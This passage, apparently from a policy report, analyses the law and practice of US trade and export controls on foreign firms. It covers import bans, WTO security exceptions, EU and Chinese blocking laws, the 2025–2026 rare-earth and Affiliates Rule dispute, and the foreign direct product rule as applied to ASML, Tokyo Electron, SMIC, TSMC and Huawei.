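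The second defence of exclusion is that officials act only at home, and a state's control over its own ports is undisputed. Critics reply that where the act takes place matters less than its purpose, which is to make a firm in country B refuse a sale that B may have permitted. They argue that if country A could not lawfully forbid the sale directly, it should not be able to do so through its customs service. China's objection is broader. After President Trump signed the Graham Act, China's commerce ministry said it opposes unilateral sanctions without United Nations authorisation or a basis in international law, according to Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026).

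The argument about purpose has some force, but it would also apply to many laws that few people consider illegitimate. The European Union, for example, refuses fish that foreign boats caught illegally, and it has adopted a ban on goods made with forced labour. These laws also try to change what people do abroad. But they depend on how the imported product itself was caught or made, whereas the missile penalty can keep out a company's plastic-moulding machines because it sold a winding machine to someone else. The less the barred goods have to do with the offending sale, the more the ban looks like a fine for conduct in another country.

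For weapons, country A can also point to a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that requires every state to maintain effective export controls on goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. A government that lets its firms sell such goods to any buyer may be neglecting this duty, so it has weak grounds to complain that A has overridden its decision to allow the sales. No resolution imposes a similar duty for advanced chips or rented computing power.

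### The Soviet pipeline and the Dutch geophones

In 1982 the United States went well beyond closing its own market and tried to stop European companies from supplying a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. President Reagan had restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. Many of these companies had already signed contracts.

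European governments told the companies to deliver. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and Britain forbade several firms to obey the American rules. When companies delivered, the Commerce Department cut off their access to American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November, less than five months after he extended them.

A Dutch court considered the legal question in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, decided on 17 September 1982. A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, ground sensors that surveyors use to look for oil, from Sensor, a Dutch company. The terms of delivery listed the Soviet Union, according to Quimbee's brief of the case. Sensor belonged to a group based in Houston and said the American embargo prevented it from delivering.

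The court looked for a ground on which the United States could regulate this sale. It considered three:

- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, but Sensor was Dutch. Under the two countries' own friendship treaty, a company has the nationality of the country under whose law it was formed, whoever owns it.
- **Protection.** A state may act against conduct abroad that endangers its security or other vital interests, such as the counterfeiting of its currency. The court did not think a foreign-policy dispute with Moscow qualified.
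- **Effects.** A state may act against conduct abroad that has direct and unlawful effects on its territory. A sale of geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no such effects in the United States.

The court therefore ordered Sensor to deliver. A trial court's decision binds nobody outside the Netherlands, but it shows where judges are likely to resist such controls. The geophones were not American goods, so the court did not have to decide whether the United States may control its own products after export, which is what most re-export rules try to do.

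An import ban would have given the Dutch court much less to reject. If Washington had said only that it would keep Sensor's products out of the United States if Sensor filled the order, Sensor would have had no American prohibition to plead as an excuse, and the court would have enforced an ordinary contract. Sensor would then have delivered the geophones and lost its American customers, because a Dutch court cannot order Americans to buy from it.

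Re-export rules and import bans are closer in practice than this suggests. The Commerce Department could not send officers to seize compressors in France, so in 1982 it punished companies as an import ban does, by denying them something it controlled at home. But unlike a company under an import ban, a company that breaks a re-export rule has also committed an offence under American law, so it may owe a fine and its managers may risk arrest when they travel.

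### When trade law forbids a ban

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on goods, limits members' freedom to stop trading with one another. Article XI forbids bans and quotas on other members' products, whatever form they take, and leaves tariffs as the normal way to protect a market. A ban on everything that one Chinese company makes is a ban on Chinese products, so it breaks Article XI unless an exception applies. It probably also breaks Article I, which requires a member to treat every other member's products as well as it treats those of the most favoured one.

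Only governments can bring a WTO case, so a company barred from a market has to persuade its own government to file one. A company from Iran or North Korea has no government that can do so, because neither country is a WTO member.

Procurement bans come under a separate treaty, the Agreement on Government Procurement, which only some WTO members have joined, including the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China has been negotiating to join since 2007 but is not yet a member, so the United States does not violate the agreement when it stops buying from a Chinese supplier. It does owe equal treatment to Japanese and Dutch suppliers, at least for the agencies and contract sizes the agreement covers.

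The agreement lets a government exclude a supplier for reasons such as bankruptcy, a final judgment for a serious crime, or professional misconduct. A sale that the supplier's own government licensed hardly fits any of these. The agreement's security exception covers purchases of arms and purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". Because the exception depends on what the government is buying, it would be difficult to use it to exclude a company's office copiers as a penalty for its subsidiary's past sale of a milling machine.

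Nobody knows how a WTO panel would decide such a case, although one nearly ruled on a Massachusetts law. The 1996 law put companies at a disadvantage in bidding for state contracts if they did business in Burma. The EU and Japan complained under the WTO's procurement agreement that the state was punishing their companies for lawful business in a third country. They let the case lapse while American courts considered the law, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck the law down because it conflicted with federal sanctions on Burma.

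### The security exception

Most of the legal argument over import bans is about Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

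The United States has long maintained that the words "it considers" leave the whole question to the member taking the action. A panel rejected that view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, which it decided in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel's reasoning had four steps:

1. A panel can decide for itself whether one of the three categories applies.
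2. An emergency in international relations means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not count.
3. The member decides what its essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith.
4. The member also decides what is necessary, but the measure must be at least plausible as protection for those interests.

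Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had clearly been in crisis since 2014 and the transit restrictions were not an implausible response. The test is therefore easy to pass once a real emergency exists.

In December 2022, panels ruled in five cases that the United States had failed to show an emergency. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each challenged the 2018 American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States blamed a glut of steel on world markets for weakening its industry, but the panels found that the glut was not an emergency comparable in gravity to war. In the fifth case, Hong Kong challenged a rule that its goods be labelled "China", which the United States had introduced after Beijing tightened its control over the city. That panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns, but noted that the United States still traded and cooperated with Hong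 Kong in many ways, and held that relations had not come close enough to a breakdown.

These rulings make it hard to defend a ban on a Chinese firm as a response to an emergency between the United States and China. The two countries trade heavily, and their presidents met several times in 2026. American lawyers would do better to rely on the category for military supplies. A winding machine sold to a missile factory supplies a military establishment, and a ban on the seller arguably relates to that sale, even though the goods it blocks are civilian. No panel has ruled on that argument. Opposing lawyers would argue that the category lets a state restrict only the military trade itself, not unrelated goods from the same company.

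The argument is much weaker if the firm supplied computing power to a commercial developer. Neither the nuclear nor the military category fits a data centre that trains a chatbot, unless the government can show that the armed forces use it. An import ban therefore has a better chance under trade law with a weapons trigger than with one based on computing power alone.

### What a ruling is worth

A WTO member that loses a case can avoid nearly all the consequences. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A panel's ruling takes effect only after any appeal is over, so a government can postpone the ruling indefinitely by appealing. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings in January 2023. It also said it would not let WTO panels decide matters of national security.

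Some WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate without WTO approval when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. A favourable ruling therefore has some value for a large economy, which can present its retaliation as a response to a proven breach. Malaysia or Norway would gain less, since the threat of their tariffs is unlikely to change US policy.

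Even a binding ruling would do little for the company. WTO remedies apply only to the future and do not compensate anyone for lost sales. A panel usually takes two years or more to rule, and by then a missile penalty with the minimum term may have ended.

### European blocking and anti-coercion laws

Governments have therefore written their own laws. The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 against American laws that penalised trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya, and in 2018 it added the sanctions on Iran that the United States had just restored. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the laws in its annex. It stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments that apply those laws and lets companies sue for the damage the laws cause them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously harm its interests or the EU's.

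The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the statute in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* in December 2021. Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet services to the Iranian bank's Hamburg branch and cancelled the contracts soon after the United States blocked the bank in November 2018. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

The Court held that the statute applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests it was complying with the American law, it must prove that it had another motive. If it fails to, a court can cancel the termination, unless that would have disproportionate effects on the company. Judges must weigh the company's likely losses and may hold it against the company if it never asked the Commission for permission.

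The judgment makes the statute easier to use but does not change why it failed to keep European firms in Iran. A German company that breaks the statute risks a fine of up to €500,000. If its American business is worth €10 billion, even a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing that business is an expected loss of €1 million. A company that cares only about money will pay the fine or find a commercial reason for leaving. The judgment also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their motives, which makes it even harder to find out how many are deterred by American threats.

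The statute covers none of the weapons laws that lead to an American import ban, because the EU has not put them in the annex. If the EU added them, *Bank Melli* suggests that a company could break European law by giving up a lawful sale to protect its American market, even if nobody had ordered it to. But it is hard to imagine the EU adding them, because that would forbid its companies from refusing to supply a missile programme.

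The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt or drop a policy. The Commission investigates, the member governments decide by a qualified majority whether there is coercion, and the EU tries to negotiate. If negotiation fails, the EU can respond with tariffs, import and export restrictions, limits on investment, or exclusion from public contracts. It did not use the instrument in the first two years.

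An American ban on a European firm is more likely to count as coercion if it targets the policy of the firm's government rather than the firm's own conduct. Barring a toolmaker for breaking Dutch law puts no pressure on Dutch policy. But if Washington bars it for a sale that the Dutch government licensed, and says the ban will end when the Netherlands tightens its rules, the ban closely fits the definition of coercion. American officials can reduce this risk by penalising only what the firm's own government prohibits, as the old CoCom section does.

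### China's laws and the 2026 additions

China now has more ways to respond than the EU, and has begun to use them. In 2020 it created a list of "unreliable entities", and in January 2021 its commerce ministry issued blocking rules modelled partly on the EU's. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 allows the government to freeze assets, refuse visas and prohibit transactions, and forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese people and companies.

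The ministry soon invoked the law in a warning about advanced chips. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in breach of American export controls, so companies might break those controls by using them. The ministry replied that anyone who carried out this guidance, or helped to, might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Infobae's *El régimen de China amenazó a EEUU con tomar “medidas firmes”* (2025).

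In April 2026 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued two more sets of regulations. Decree 834, on supply chains, lets officials investigate foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese firms or discriminate against them, and then restrict those companies' trade and investment, according to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026). Under Decree 835, on "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", the justice ministry decides whether a foreign measure is improper based on international law, the foreign state's connection to the conduct, and the harm to China. It can then forbid anyone to obey the measure and put those who promote it on a "malicious entity list". People's Daily Online's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) adds that affected Chinese companies can sue, with official support, those who enforce the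 measure.

Under Article 4 of Decree 835, China also claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with the country. The Chinese government therefore no longer objects in principle to regulating foreigners abroad, only to how the United States and others do it. A draft law would also let Chinese prosecutors bring cases against foreigners who harm the national interest, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Как Китай расширяет комплекс мер по противодействию западным санкциям* (2026).

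China's commerce ministry first used its 2021 blocking rules on 2 May 2026, when it ordered companies not to recognise or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners accused of buying Iranian oil (Yilmaz 2026, *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms*). Global Times defended the order in *China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order*, citing the EU's 1996 blocking statute as a precedent.

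The justice ministry has also used the new regulations against Europe. In May it declared that an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, was unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. In August it said the same of an investigation into the Chinese retailer JD.com's bid for a German company, and forbade anyone to help with the investigation, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026).

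### Two governments, two orders

In April the US Treasury warned banks worldwide about the risk of dealing with independent Chinese refiners, according to NDTV's *China Invokes First-ever "Blocking Order" Against US Sanctions*. A European bank whose Shanghai branch holds an account for one of the five refiners may lose its access to dollars if it keeps the account. If it closes the account, the refiner can sue it in a Chinese court, and officials can freeze the bank's assets in China.

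The bank has a few ways to avoid the conflict, none of them reliable. It can ask the Chinese ministry for an exemption, which the 2021 rules allow, but it would have to explain that it wants to obey American sanctions. It can ask the Treasury for a licence. Or it can close the account for a commercial reason, such as bad credit, and hope that both governments accept it. If none of these works, it will probably obey whichever government can hurt it more. For most international banks that is still the United States, but a carmaker that sells more cars in China than in America could reasonably obey China instead.

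Goods manufacturers face the same problem. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) warns that a company may trigger a Chinese investigation by ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions. If the United States barred a Chinese component maker, an American company could not lawfully import the parts, but it could have to explain to Chinese officials why its factories in China had also stopped ordering them.

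China's blocking laws can make it illegal for a firm to take the step that would get an import ban lifted, even though the ban itself doesn't order the firm to do anything. China Great Wall got off the Treasury's list by promising a compliance programme, but a Chinese company that made the same promise today could be accused of carrying out an improper foreign measure. If American officials also wanted to inspect its export records, it might need Beijing's permission to hand them over.

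The decrees could also make a case harder to prove. Decree 834 increases scrutiny of efforts to collect supply-chain information in China, such as questionnaires and audits. It does not ban lawful enquiries, but it makes them riskier for contractors, who under section 5949 will have to ask their suppliers where their chips come from.

### The Affiliates Rule and the rare earths

China's most effective response to an American listing policy came from its control of rare earths, not from any of these laws. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China refines 91% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of the magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

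China restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs. On 29 September, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, its ownership test for the Entity List. The Chinese commerce ministry complained that the rule would hit thousands of Chinese companies. On 9 October, the ministry announced far wider controls on rare earths and new controls on industrial diamonds and lithium batteries.

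The new Chinese rules copied American methods. They required a licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, much as the United States controls foreign goods made with its technology. They also extended restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries in which those companies held at least a 50% stake, as the American Affiliates Rule does. American officials would have had trouble defending that rule while calling the Chinese ones an abuse of jurisdiction.

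President Trump threatened to add a 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, according to Reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*. Instead, he and President Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its October controls, according to Mondaq (2026). The rule had been in force for six weeks.

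The order of events suggests retaliation, but the Affiliates Rule was probably not the only cause. Officials are unlikely to have written such detailed controls in ten days, so China must have prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion. It also wanted a stronger position before the summit. The exchange shows that the United States was willing to give up a rule about listed companies to protect its supply of minerals. Because the bargain did not concern what companies on the Entity List had done, China never had to defend their conduct.

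China's retaliation against the American rule also hurt people who had not wanted the rule. A carmaker in Michigan that could not get magnets had nothing to do with export controls on Chinese chip companies. In the Toshiba case, the proposed ban itself determined which American companies would suffer, but here China chose them, and it chose ones that Washington could not ignore.

### Retaliation during the truce

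China and the United States continued to impose penalties on each other after the truce. After the Pentagon added Chinese companies to its military list in June 2026, China restricted exports to 56 American companies, according to *China sanctions 56 US companies in retaliation for military-linked blacklist* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. On 5 August, China announced a larger package in response to American restrictions on Chinese telecoms firms, drones, routers and other equipment. It barred six American organisations from dealings in China over their support for sanctions related to Xinjiang, tightened controls on drone parts going to the United States, and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. The ministry called these steps "overall restrained", as quoted in China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

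China showed more restraint in October, when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction". The ministry uses this phrase often. The ban cost Chinese companies little because few American agencies were probably using their products, so an expensive response would have made little sense.

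The BIS rule on chips in foreign data centres was a more serious test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) described a tacit bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials were already complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly. BIS released the rule on 16 November. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

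China could easily have carried out the threat by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, it extended the suspension into January. Beijing may consider the rule tolerable, or it may be saving its strongest leverage for the next round of talks. The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November had produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

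The United States and China have also linked the timing of the Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth controls. In September they agreed to extend the truce by two months, and on 9 November both published notices extending their suspensions to 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported China's extension. BIS gave no substantive reason for its extension and did not consider the public comments on the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

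BIS has neither withdrawn nor changed the rule, so it will return when the suspension ends unless the bureau acts again, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out. At the end of November the suspension's end date had not changed, and National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) said the outcome might depend as much on trade diplomacy as on export policy. Whether a listed company's subsidiary can buy American parts in February may depend more on the trade talks than on the subsidiary's own record.

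## Reaching foreign makers of chips and chipmaking tools

The United States can already reach many foreign chip companies through the foreign direct product rule, whatever happens to the Affiliates Rule. The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. If a Chinese company designs a chip and a Taiwanese factory makes it, the factory may need an American licence to deliver it, even if neither company ships anything from America.

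The rule is a form of export denial that limits what a foreign maker may sell to third parties. It reaches so far because five companies sell most of the world's chipmaking machines, and three of them are American: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The other two are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. A factory that makes advanced chips almost certainly uses some American machines.

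### A test in five steps

BIS has written several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers, but a foreign seller can work through most of them in much the same order.

1. Did American technology make the item? It counts if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, for example because engineers built it from an American design. It also counts if it came from a factory where an important machine was itself such a product. Since December 2024 a chipmaking tool can count merely because it contains a chip from such a factory.
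2. Is it the right kind of item? Each version covers only certain entries on the control list.
3. Where is it going, or to whom? Some versions cover everyone in a group of countries, such as Country Group D:5. Others cover only companies that BIS has marked with a particular footnote on the Entity List.
4. Does the seller know where it is going? Having reason to know is enough.
5. Does an exemption apply? If not, the seller needs a licence.

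Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching machine from its own designs and sells it to a Chinese chip factory that has the relevant footnote. A controller inside the machine contains a chip made in Taiwan. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), American tools are so common in chip factories that a seller can presume any chip was made with at least one. The Korean company should assume that its machine passes the first step. If the machine is also a listed type, the company needs an American licence, even though neither the machine nor the chip has entered the United States.

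### From Huawei to chipmaking tools

BIS first used the rule against a major company in 2020. It had put Huawei on the Entity List a year earlier, but that did little to stop Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, from making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. In August it added chips that Huawei bought ready-made, and TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in September.

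Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. Part of the drop came from selling its cheaper phone brand, Honor, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get enough chips. An American import ban would have achieved almost nothing, since Huawei already had very few American customers. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and by 2024 its revenue had nearly returned to the 2020 level.

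In October 2022 BIS applied the rule to advanced computing chips and to parts for supercomputers. The version for chips covered powerful chips going to anyone in China, so BIS no longer had to name each buyer. A year later BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, then needed a licence to send them chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

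The December 2024 rule targeted chipmaking tools, in two versions. One covers the most sensitive tools when they are bound for Macau or a D:5 country. The other covers a wider range of tools and parts, but only if a company with the new Footnote 5 designation is involved in the deal. BIS said it had found that Chinese companies kept buying foreign tools that were made with American technology or needed chips made with it to work.

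The exemptions covered the two foreign companies that mattered most, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. A tool shipped from either country generally needs no American licence under these versions, unless the seller belongs to a group from China or another D:5 country. South Korea and Taiwan are not exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the exemption by saying that the exempt countries' governments belong to the export-control regimes and can control important tools themselves. Dutch and Japanese officials therefore decide what the two companies may sell to China, and Washington has to persuade them to stop a sale.

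BIS reviews applications to supply Footnote 5 companies case by case if a foreign tool outside the rule does the same job, since refusing the licence would only shift the order to another supplier. It also explained that a machine already in a Chinese warehouse does not need a new licence when its owner installs it in the factory it was meant for. A Chinese chipmaker that buys early can therefore keep expanding after the rules change.

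### Where the rule stops

The rule does not cover products made without any American technology. The presumption about chips leaves few such products in this industry, but China has a strong incentive to create them. Suppose a Chinese toolmaker builds an etching machine from Chinese parts, and the chips inside it come from a factory that uses only Chinese equipment. The machine does not meet the first condition of the test, so it needs no American licence wherever it is shipped.

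Washington could still bar the toolmaker from the American market, cut it off from dollars, or press its government to stop the sale. A Chinese toolmaker that sells only in China would lose nothing from an import ban and could take payment in yuan. Beijing, which has urged its industry to become independent of foreign suppliers, would refuse to stop the sale. These options would be much stronger against a European firm that had removed every American part from its machines, because the firm would probably still want to sell to factories in Arizona and Texas.

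The rule can also cover products that American officials cannot intercept. SMIC makes Huawei's chips on foreign equipment, some of it American, so under American law it needs licences to deliver them. But a truck can take the chips from a factory in Shanghai to one in Shenzhen without passing any official who enforces American law. BIS enforces the rule abroad by fining companies, charging their managers or cutting off their supplies. Seagate paid its penalty over Huawei because it is run largely from the United States. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020 and has much less to fear from another American order.

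### What ASML, Tokyo Electron and SMIC could lose

ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. It is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require, and it has never shipped one to China. Its next-best machines, called immersion machines, shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water, and Nikon of Japan is its only real competitor for them. Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition machines, and estimates that it also makes about nine-tenths of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals.

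The companies' own annual figures show that each would lose little from an American import ban compared with losing the Chinese market. Tokyo Electron's figures are rounded and cover all of North America, and SMIC's are for "America".

| Firm and year | Total sales | United States | China | American supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2024 | €28.3 billion | 16% | 36% | Light sources from California, other modules from Connecticut |
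| Tokyo Electron, year to March 2025 | ¥2.4 trillion | About 10% | About 40% | Components, and chips made with American tools |
| SMIC, 2024 | $8.0 billion | 12% | 85% | American machines already in its factories |

In 2024 ASML sold about €4.5 billion in the United States and €10.2 billion in China. If Washington had made it choose between the two markets, and ASML had cared only about that year's sales, it would have chosen China. But *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's share of ASML's sales fell to 29.1% in 2025 and that ASML expects about 20% in 2026. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the technology site IO+, gives 33% for 2025, probably because it counts sales of machines but not servicing. At 20%, China's share would be only slightly larger than the American share was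 in 2024.

But Washington could not credibly threaten to ban ASML's machines. Intel and the American factories of TSMC and Samsung need EUV machines, which they can buy only from ASML. Chipmakers could avoid the ban by building their next factories in Taiwan or South Korea and installing the same machines there. ASML would win back much of the lost business, and the United States would lose the factories it has been subsidising.

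ASML is far more exposed through its American-made parts. A subsidiary in San Diego makes light sources for its machines, and a factory in Connecticut makes other modules. A threat to stop all exports of these parts would be hardly more credible than an import ban, because it would put ASML's sales everywhere at risk, including those to American chipmakers. The United States could credibly threaten a narrower restriction, letting the parts go to the Netherlands on condition that ASML does not put them in machines for certain Chinese factories. ASML would then lose only the sales that the United States wants to stop.

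Tokyo Electron earns about four times as much in China as in North America, so an import ban alone would not make it leave China. The United States could carry out a ban more easily against Tokyo Electron than against ASML, because American chipmakers could buy many of the same etching and deposition machines from Lam Research or Applied Materials. They would have more trouble replacing its coating machines. Restricting American components would also hurt Tokyo Electron, but it could probably replace them with Japanese parts more easily than ASML could replace its light sources. Pressure through the Japanese government is likely to work best, because that government can stop sales that American rules exempt.

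Threatening to close the American market gives the United States little leverage over SMIC. The company attributed 12% of its 2024 sales, about $1 billion, to America. It assigns sales by the customer's headquarters, so some of those chips go straight to factories in Asia without passing through American customs. Chinese customers could also take up much of the capacity that lost American sales would free. The coming federal ban on products containing SMIC's chips will reduce its sales somewhat, but the company needs foreign machines, spare parts and engineers far more than it needs foreign customers. American toolmakers are already barred from supplying its advanced factories. Further pressure would have to come from Dutch and Japanese companies withholding supplies, or from the Treasury, which could block SMIC's assets and make it risky for a foreign supplier's bank to accept SMIC's dollars.

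### Dies for a company called Sophgo

The most serious known failure of the Huawei controls happened at TSMC, which earns most of its money from American customers. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made processor die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC cut off Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments what had happened. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

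The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that Huawei obtained more than two million of these dies, enough for about a million of its next model, the 910C, which uses two. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the maximum can be twice the value of the deals. No penalty against TSMC appears to have become public since.

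A $1 billion fine would have been about 1% of TSMC's 2024 sales. North American customers accounted for about 70% of those sales, so TSMC is in principle the ideal target for a market-exclusion penalty, but a ban would stop Apple and Nvidia from getting their chips. TSMC also probably did not know who would receive the dies that Sophgo ordered. If so, the threat of a ban would have been a poor way to prevent those orders, because a company cannot weigh the risk of a penalty for a sale it believes is lawful.

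BIS responded by making foundries find out more about their customers. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the maker can show otherwise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the rule covers logic chips made with "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced processes. It also covers the packaging companies that assemble and test chips (OSATs). A foundry could overcome the presumption by working for a designer that BIS had approved or that met the criteria for authorisation. Otherwise, it could rely on certain foundries or approved packaging companies to attest to the finished chip's characteristics.

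The BIS rule of November 2026 tightened this test by stopping foundries from relying on such attestations for designers from China and other countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for designers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now generally have to be approved or authorised themselves. National Law Review (2026) advises foundries to check where both a designer and its ultimate parent are headquartered or located, because either can trigger the requirement. A new licence requirement also applies to advanced chips for an unapproved designer, wherever the foundry sends them.

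Under the new rule, TSMC could not have relied on a packaging company's word about Sophgo's chips. Huawei could still try to order through a designer in a country outside these groups, whose local owner doesn't disclose who is paying. But that takes longer to set up, and a foundry that accepts the order without asking where a small company got the money will have trouble claiming that it had no reason to know Huawei was involved.

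### Huawei's Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips. Its guidance named the 910B, 910C and 910D and relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item knowing that someone broke US export rules to make or ship it. A data centre in Malaysia that bought Ascend chips could therefore be breaking American law, even though China made the chips and was willing to sell them. Beijing responded to the guidance with a warning under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

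BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated the controls. That wording would have applied to companies in China that had bought a Chinese chip from a Chinese company. BIS soon replaced it with a warning about the risks.

The guidance is meant to take foreign customers away from a supplier, as an import ban takes away American ones. American companies were hardly buying Ascend chips, so an import ban would have cost Huawei almost nothing. Buyers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf are a more useful target because many of them also want Nvidia's chips and American finance. But nearly all of Huawei's AI business is in China, where customers risk breaking Chinese law if they follow the American guidance.

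### A tariff on chips passing through

In January 2026 President Trump imposed the first US tariff on advanced chips under this policy, a 25% charge under section 232 on a narrow group of AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. A BIS rule that week allowed exports of this class of chip to China under licence. The rule required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. It also capped shipments of each product to China at half the amount that went to customers for use in the United States, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026).

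TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they would ordinarily go to China without entering the United States. The testing requirement brought them through an American port, where the tariff applied. The government cannot legally tax exports, but this arrangement let it take a share of Nvidia's sales in China by taxing imports. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses were exempt.

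The tariff is a poor model for punishing a supplier. It applies to chips with certain specifications, regardless of who made them or what else the maker has done. TSMC owed no extra duty over Sophgo, and the exemptions spared the American buyers who would have complained about a real barrier. The tariff does show that customs officers can sort advanced chips by performance when the law gives them exact figures. It probably collects little from the Chinese trade now, since Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has said it stopped selling licensed H200s.

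### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to remove the exemption that protects ASML and Tokyo Electron. The bill would give allied countries that make chipmaking tools 150 days to adopt controls like America's. If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction over allied tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026).

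The act contains no import ban. ASML could still sell Intel every machine it makes, even if the Netherlands refused to change its rules and ASML ignored the American ones. A company that broke the new controls would face the usual penalties of export law. If a country's government refused to change its rules, the controls would also apply to its whole toolmaking industry, including companies that had never sold anything to China.

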